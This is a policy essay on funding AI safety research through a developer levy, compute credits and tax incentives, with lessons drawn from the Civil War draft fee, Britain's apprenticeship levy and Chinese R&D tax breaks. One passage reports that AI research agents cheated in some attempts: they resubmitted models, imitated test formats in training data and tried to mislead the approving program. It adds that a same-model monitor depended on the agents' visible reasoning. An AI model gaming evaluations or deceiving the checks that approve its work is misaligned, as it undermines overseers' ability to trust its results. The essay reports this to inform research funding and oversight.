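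Hiring someone from a developer brings in general skill. A person who has trained large models knows how a training run goes wrong and which records are worth reading. But a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to describe their old employer's methods, and their knowledge of those methods soon goes out of date when the developer releases new models every few months. However well the new employer pays, it still can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

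Staff on compulsory secondment would know the newest systems, but they would still hold shares in the developer and depend on it for their jobs. Someone the institute hires permanently from a developer can sell those shares and has less reason to please the old employer. Their opinion is therefore more independent, though they know less about the latest model.

A well-funded institute could buy some of that independence. Companies often compensate senior recruits for the shares they give up by leaving their old employer, and a levy could fund the same compensation. If 50 recruits each gave up shares worth $2 million, the one-time cost would be $100 million. That is expensive for 50 people, but it would be hard to hire staff with recent experience and no financial stake any other way. They could then run the assessments and write the conclusions, with the developer's engineers answering questions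 about code and records.

### Whether compute can replace some researchers

If AI agents can do part of the research, a fund could buy compute instead of competing for people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes the company's first experiments of this kind. The company gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents did better than human researchers.

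In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems, choosing ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small model that anyone can download.

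Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, on a scale where the untrained model would get 0 and a perfect model 1. The overall score was the geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test score to get more than 0. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

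The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 human researchers produced 30 proposals for seven of the ten failures, with each researcher spending up to eight hours. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

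Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest between humans and AI agents. The humans had eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, so even an excellent researcher would have been guessing to some extent. The agents could try a method, see what went wrong and improve it. The winning AI score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, and because the measurements were noisy, it was partly luck. The team adds that researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

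According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of the human proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, according to the same summary. An employer choosing between a team of agents and its best researcher would care about the second comparison. A version of the study on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

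The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 versions of the small model for half an hour each would add about $150 at $2 per chip-hour, though scoring them would cost more. By comparison, a single human proposal cost up to $1,200 for eight hours of work. Even if the agents' real cost were five times higher, a fund could run them on hundreds of problems for the price of a small team.

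Chen and colleagues also gave agents the human proposals as starting points in 30 runs, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need such guidance from experienced researchers. But all the agents had read the human literature first, and they mostly refined what they found there. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

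The experiment also depended on people to decide which failures mattered, choose tests for them and check that the tests measured the right thing. Suppose a project takes 60 hours of proposing and trying out fixes and 40 hours of building tests and checking results. If agents did the 60 hours of work on fixes, each researcher could finish 2.5 times as many projects. If only 20 of the 100 hours suited agents, each researcher could finish 25% more. Research on whether a model is hiding its goals is probably closer to the second case, because nobody has a test that reliably shows when a fix has worked.

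The team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but some imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their methods. None of the methods the team reported came from an attempt it had caught cheating. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic says may not work for future models. A fund that used agents would have to spend some of its savings on people to check them, preferably with tools from a different developer.

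A levy fund could sensibly pay for both AI agents and specialist researchers. Agents can take over much of the trial and error on problems that already have good tests, so the labour supply for that work is no longer limited to a few hundred people. The fund could then spend more of its salary budget on researchers who design tests and investigate failures that nobody has measured yet. Those researchers would become more valuable, so competition for them could drive their pay up further.

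Compute doesn't solve the problem of access either. An outside group could repeat the main experiment, because Anthropic has published the code and the small models are free to download. But Chen and colleagues also ran a second experiment, in which the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The agent had been optimising for that kind of audit, so this is weaker evidence than a hidden test would be. The second experiment still matters more for frontier models, and only Anthropic could have allowed it.

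## Letting developers choose between contributing and paying

A government that could use either money or compute can let each developer decide which to provide. The developer owes a levy, but it can reduce the bill by making approved contributions of compute, staff time or access:

payment = levy owed − credited value, but never less than zero

The credited value is the amount contributed multiplied by a credit price that the government sets, such as $2 per chip-hour. A developer with chips to spare can contribute them, while one that needs all its chips can pay. The scheme works well only if the credit price is roughly right.

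### How the credit price changes what a developer does

Suppose a developer owes $100 million and researchers can rent compute for $2 per chip-hour. Giving up 10 million chip-hours a year, mostly at night, would cost the developer $1 each. Any further hours would cost it $3 each, because it would have to delay its own work. It contributes an hour only if the credit is worth more than the hour costs.

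| Credit price per chip-hour | Hours contributed | Cash paid | Total cost to the developer | Value to researchers at market prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $2 | 10 million | $80 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| $5 | 20 million | None | $40 million | $40 million |

If each contributed hour earns a credit of 50 cents, the developer pays the full $100 million levy. At $2, the market price, it contributes its cheap hours and pays the rest, which saves it $10 million and leaves researchers no worse off. At $5, it cancels the levy by contributing 20 million hours that researchers could have rented for $40 million. A credit above the market price therefore gives researchers less, so the market price is the safest choice.

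Staff time is harder to price because researchers vary so much, and access to unreleased models has no market price. If a law credited access at $10 million, a developer with something to hide could keep evaluators out by paying an extra $10 million. It would be better to require access separately and let developers choose only between money and compute, with perhaps some staff time.

So far the developer has reported its contributions honestly. Suppose that faking a convincing record of one chip-hour costs it 50 cents and auditors catch one false hour in five. When they do, the developer loses the credit and pays a fine of the same size. Its expected gain from a false hour is

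0.8 × credit price − 0.2 × credit price − $0.50

At a credit price of 50 cents, the developer loses 20 cents on each hour it falsely claims. At $2, it gains 70 cents per false hour, so after contributing its 10 million cheap hours, it would rather invent another 40 million than pay $80 million. At $5, it gains $2.50 per false hour, which is more than the $2 it would save by contributing a real hour that costs $3. Raising the fine to four times the credit price would make false claims unprofitable at any price.

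Fines work less well against relabelling, because the hours are real and an auditor may have nothing false to point to.

### The $300 payment of 1863

A law can also require developers to supply a set number of chip-hours and let them pay for any they don't supply. Setting the price per hour too low does more damage under this design. If a developer owed 50 million hours and could pay 50 cents for each one it didn't supply, it could pay $25 million instead of supplying any. At a market price of $2 an hour, that would rent only 12.5 million hours.

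The US Congress made a similar mistake during the Civil War. Under the draft law of March 1863, a drafted man could hire a substitute or pay the government $300, which it was supposed to use to find someone else. But federal, state and local governments were soon offering recruits bounties that often totaled more than $300. The payment option also limited what drafted men would offer substitutes, since nobody would pay a substitute $400 when he could pay the government $300 instead.

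About 87,000 men paid instead of serving, while only about 46,000 drafted men served in person. The government collected roughly $26 million but still needed soldiers. In July 1864 Congress limited the option to pay to conscientious objectors, and substitutes became more expensive.

The $300 fee for avoiding the Union draft was too little to replace a soldier, but it was a large part of a labourer's yearly wages, and resentment of it contributed to the New York draft riots of July 1863. A fee for avoiding a compute contribution could likewise be too low to replace the compute and still be a burden that small developers resent. Exempting small developers would be better than lowering the fee for everyone, because a lower fee would also let the largest developers out cheaply.

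### Weitzman on prices and quantities

Governments can require a fixed amount of research or offer a price for it, and choosing between the two is a version of an old problem in economics. Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a government that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result by ordering the right quantity or by setting the price at which producers would choose to supply it.

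The two methods give different results when the government has to commit itself before it knows the cost. If it orders a quantity, it gets that quantity however expensive it turns out to be, whereas if it sets a price, producers supply less when their costs are high and more when they are low.

A duty to contribute compute fixes the amount contributed, and a credit for each chip-hour fixes the price. A levy that funds research fixes the budget, but not the amount of compute or its price.

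Weitzman's main result, in slightly simpler notation, is

advantage of fixing a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how fast the cost of one more unit rises as the quantity grows, and b is how fast the benefit of one more unit falls. The term σ² is the variance of the cost, which measures how uncertain the government is about it. Fixing a price is better than fixing a quantity if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

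Suppose the government wants 100 million chip-hours of safety research and expects the last hour to cost $2 and be worth $2. The true cost is equally likely to be 50 cents higher or 50 cents lower. Each additional million hours raises the cost of the next hour by 2 cents. If the government offers $2 an hour, developers will supply 75 million hours when the cost is high and 125 million when it is low.

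If each additional million hours lowers the benefit of the next hour by only half a cent, offering a price is better by $4.7 million on average. If it lowers the benefit by 6 cents, ordering 100 million hours is better by $12.5 million, because the hours lost in the bad case would have been very valuable. Doubling the uncertainty, so that the cost could be a dollar higher or lower, would quadruple both figures. Uncertainty about the cost therefore doesn't favor either method, but it makes choosing the wrong one more expensive.

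Uncertainty about the benefit affects the choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity only if benefits and costs move together, as they might in AI. A boom could raise chip prices and researchers' pay just as new models made safety research more urgent. Developers offered a fixed price would then cut back on the research when it was needed more. Weitzman found that such a link strengthens the case for fixing a quantity.

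One of his examples of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and the military to provide aircraft would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But it would be better than offering a price and hoping the right number turned up, because too few planes would mean disaster.

Safety research isn't obviously like this. Knowledge accumulates, so researchers can often make up for a shortfall later, and it may do little harm. The comparison with a rescue is better if researchers need a particular result before a deadline. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a case, in which the final AI model's monthly risk is about 57 times the regulator's limit. Safety knowledge has to halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its compute for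 safety research.

A fixed quantity of compute doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of safety, however. Gan applies Weitzman's comparison to rules for AI and finds that setting shares of compute fixes the dates when new capabilities arrive but leaves the risk uncertain, while a limit on risk leaves the dates uncertain. In his scenario, minimum shares of compute for safety and customers lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on how safety research works. If the research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the probability by 5.4 points, because the developer would spend longer with each dangerous model.

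The answer may also differ between compute and staff. Over a few years, chip makers can probably expand faster than universities can train specialists, so the cost of extra compute should rise more slowly. A small mistake in the price would then lead to a large mistake in the quantity, which is a reason to require the compute directly if a shortfall would be serious. The cost of experienced researchers may rise very steeply, in which case setting a price and requiring a quantity would produce about the same amount.

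The case for a price is stronger with several developers, because those with low costs can supply more. If five developers had equal shares and their costs varied independently, the $12.5 million advantage of a fixed quantity in the steep case would become a $2.5 million advantage for a price. But AI developers buy the same chips and compete for the same staff, so their costs probably rise and fall together. In this example, a price is better only if the correlation between their costs is below about 0.17.

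Weitzman mentions a way to keep the benefits of both. The government fixes the total and lets producers trade their shares of it, as the economist J. H. Dales had proposed for pollution. A developer with spare chips could contribute more than it owed and sell the surplus credits to a competitor that was short. The government would get the full 100 million hours from the developers that could provide them most cheaply. With only five developers, though, one that held most of the spare credits could overcharge its rivals.

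### Relabelled training under Britain's apprenticeship levy

Britain has let large employers use a levy to pay for approved training since April 2017. Employers with a pay bill above £3 million owe 0.5% of the excess, so one with a pay bill of £23 million owes £100,000 a year. In England, the money went into an account, the government added 10%, and the employer could spend it on training and assessing apprentices, including existing staff. Money not spent within 24 months expired.

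An employer about to lose £110,000 has a reason to spend it on almost anything that qualifies, and it gains most by spending it on training it would have bought anyway. The National Audit Office's *The apprenticeships programme* (2019) found that some employers were replacing accountancy graduate schemes and advanced management courses with apprenticeships. The auditors warned that public money might be subsidising training that would have happened without it.

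The share of new apprenticeships at higher levels rose from 5.3% in 2015/16 to 12.8% in 2017/18, while the total number fell by 26%. In a survey by CIPD, the professional body for human resources, more than a third of employers were looking to use the apprenticeship levy for general leadership and management training. EDSK, an education think tank, estimated that £551 million of levy money was going to management and professional development courses. In *Will levy reform solve the apprenticeship slump?* (Storer, 2026), Alison Wolf, a professor of public sector management, says that companies "tie themselves up in knots" to fit the training they want into the levy's rules.

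Some evidence points away from relabelling. Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*, compared employers that paid the levy with similar ones that didn't, before and after it began. Among employers just large enough to pay, apprenticeship starts rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per 100 employees relative to the others. Other training did not fall as a result, so they concluded that the levy probably had a net positive effect.

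However, their training records cover only apprenticeships and other publicly funded courses. If a company turned its privately funded graduate scheme into an apprenticeship, the data would show the new apprenticeship but not the old scheme. The study is reasonable evidence that the levy didn't displace other publicly funded courses, but it can't rule out the relabelling that worried the auditors.

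The government took nine years to remove some of the most popular management courses. Camden (2026) reports in *Apprenticeship budget to rise to £3.3bn amid savings scramble* that ministers decided to stop funding 16 types of apprenticeship, which could save up to £300 million a year. FE News' *Navigating the Latest Apprenticeship Funding Changes* lists team leader, departmental manager and chartered manager among them, but also quotes a university advising employers to consider the project manager apprenticeship, which kept its funding. Developers would adapt just as quickly to a revised list of approved safety research.

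The government also planned to end the 10% top-up in August 2026 and make unspent money expire after 12 months instead of 24 (Ashworth, 2026, *Apprenticeship reform is squeezing the very SMEs it needs most*). A shorter deadline could encourage more relabelling of existing training, because new training takes time to plan. An AI developer that hasn't found a worthwhile contribution by the deadline should have to pay the research fund. It would then have less reason to rush, since the money would still support research.

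The British levy doesn't guarantee that outcome. Camden reports that the levy is forecast to raise £4.5 billion in 2026–27, of which about £700 million would go to neither apprenticeships in England nor the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a November 2026 review, the former minister Alan Milburn recommended that the Treasury stop keeping part of the money and that the levy end in its current form, according to Wonkhe's *Milburn goes big on changing the apprenticeship system* (2026). The government was already turning the levy into a broader Growth and Skills Levy that also pays for short courses, including some in AI.

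### Relabelled research in China

A Chinese tax break provides a better measure of relabelling. Companies that spend a large enough share of their sales on research can qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of the usual 25%. The required share depends on the company's size.

Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million, and must spend 3% of its sales on research to qualify for a tax break. If it spends 25 million, it is 5 million short. Spending another 5 million would save it about 10 million in tax, so the extra research would be worth doing even if it produced nothing. Recording 5 million of office costs as research would save the same tax without any new research.

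Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, combined tax records with a model of how companies respond to the threshold. Reported research spending rose significantly, but they estimate relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the increase. The relabelled spending included administrative costs, according to the same team's 2017 summary. Their estimate is close to the 20–30% of claimed research spending that US tax authorities disallowed each year in Romer's account.

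If AI developers relabelled spending at the Chinese rate, about $76 million of every $100 million in credited contributions would be real research, and some of that research would have happened without the credit. The rate could be higher for AI safety, because safety research is harder to tell from capability research than research is from office costs. It could also be lower, because auditors could examine five developers much more closely than a tax office can examine thousands of companies.

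Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. An ordinary credit rewards every yuan a company reports, but a company that has reached the threshold gains nothing by relabelling more. For AI, a government could halve a developer's levy once auditors had verified a substantial contribution, say 20 million chip-hours, and give no discount for smaller amounts. The auditors would then have to look very carefully at any developer that reported just over 20 million.

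### Tax credits for AI safety research

A government can also offer the credit without the levy. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US technology advocacy group, began pressing Republicans to add a 25% credit to that year's budget reconciliation bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law Congress passed that July did not include the credit.

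Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company could claim a tax credit only if it spent more on qualifying research than in the previous year and published its findings, with redactions where security required them. It would also have to maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models improved. The credit would expire after ten years. The publication rule should discourage companies from claiming the credit for capability research, for the same reasons as in the AI Futures Project's plan.

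Qualifying research would cover eight areas, including alignment, interpretability, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. Customers already pay for some of this, such as better privacy controls, so a company could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway.

The baseline rule is supposed to prevent this, but its effect depends on whether the credit applies to all of a company's research spending or only to the increase, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose a company spent $39 million last year and spends $40 million this year. If the credit applies only to the increase, the company gets $250,000. If it applies to all $40 million, the company gets $10 million for adding $1 million of research. It could get almost as much by relabelling a few thousand dollars of other spending as research, so its cheapest plan would be to increase its reported spending very slightly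 every year.

Paying only for the increase in spending is better value, but it can weaken the incentive to spend more. Spending an extra $1 million this year earns a $250,000 credit but also raises next year's baseline, which can cut next year's credit by the same amount. The company then gains little more than a year's interest on the $250,000, or about $12,000 at 5%. Setting the baseline as a fixed share of the company's total research budget would avoid this, and the baseline would rise as the company grew.

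The value of the credit is also unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with an imaginary developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is a quarter of that spending, or $10 million, which Haykel describes as income exempt from tax. At the US corporate rate of 21%, the exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, about 5% of its research spending, while a true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

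Either version of the credit is worth nothing in the short run to a developer that owes no tax, which according to Ramzanali includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such developers the credit in cash or let them transfer it to other companies. Otherwise, the credit would mainly help profitable companies such as Google. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals can often make everyone less safe, so favouring profitable companies could be harmful as well as unfair.

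*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, by law professors Eyal and Arbel, proposes tax penalties as well as credits. Developers would get tax breaks for safety research, and customers would get credits for buying AI products that met safety standards. Developers that failed to meet the standards would pay penalties, which would fund public safety research. Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, writes that the government could also take back earlier tax breaks from a company whose AI caused a serious safety failure.

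Eyal and Arbel model their research credit on the one the United States gives for testing drugs for rare diseases. A drug trial has a clear purpose, and regulators decide whether the drug works. They accept that AI safety has no such endpoint, but argue that waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability research. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories later. This is reasonable for a small credit, but Britain's experience suggests that companies would resist losing any category they had come to rely on.

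Taking back credits would give developers a reason to check that their safety research worked, but also a reason to hide failures, unless the law reduced the penalty for those that reported problems promptly. The penalties would be a poor source of research money, because the fund would get nothing if every developer met the standards.

*Racing to Safety*, the version Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published in 2026, mainly argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. That makes tax credits easier to pass when politicians worry about losing a race with China. But it also means credits wouldn't slow capability research, whereas a levy might.

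### Who pays for a credit

Developers pay a levy, though they may pass some of it on to customers or suppliers, while taxpayers fund a credit. The table shows the direct cost of $40 million of safety research under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 million levy that funds the research | $40 million | Nothing |
| 25% credit on all the research | $30 million | $10 million |
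| $10 million of untaxed income | $37.9 million | $2.1 million |
| 25% credit that a loss-making developer can't use | $40 million | Nothing |

Taxpayers can pay a lot for each extra dollar of research. A 25% credit on $40 million of research costs them $10 million. If the developer would have spent $35 million without the credit, the credit adds $5 million of research, at a cost of $2 per extra dollar. If the developer would have spent $39 million anyway, the credit adds $1 million, at a cost of $10 per extra dollar.

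A 25% credit would also be too small for research that mainly benefits the public. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer doing the $100 million project alone would need a credit of at least 60% to break even. Even if all five split the cost of the $300 million version, they would pay $225 million after the credit to save $200 million.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a model of companies that build products on an AI provider's model. Subsidies raise safety investment and profits but need public money. Audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they reduce profits and might slow AI adoption.

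Crediting contributions against a levy keeps the cost off taxpayers, but every dollar of overstated credit comes out of the research fund. If a developer owed $100 million but claimed $40 million in credit by relabelling work it had already planned, the fund would get only $60 million. The law could limit the damage by capping credits at, say, half of the levy. If it also made the claims public, researchers who depended on the fund would have good reason to complain about false ones.
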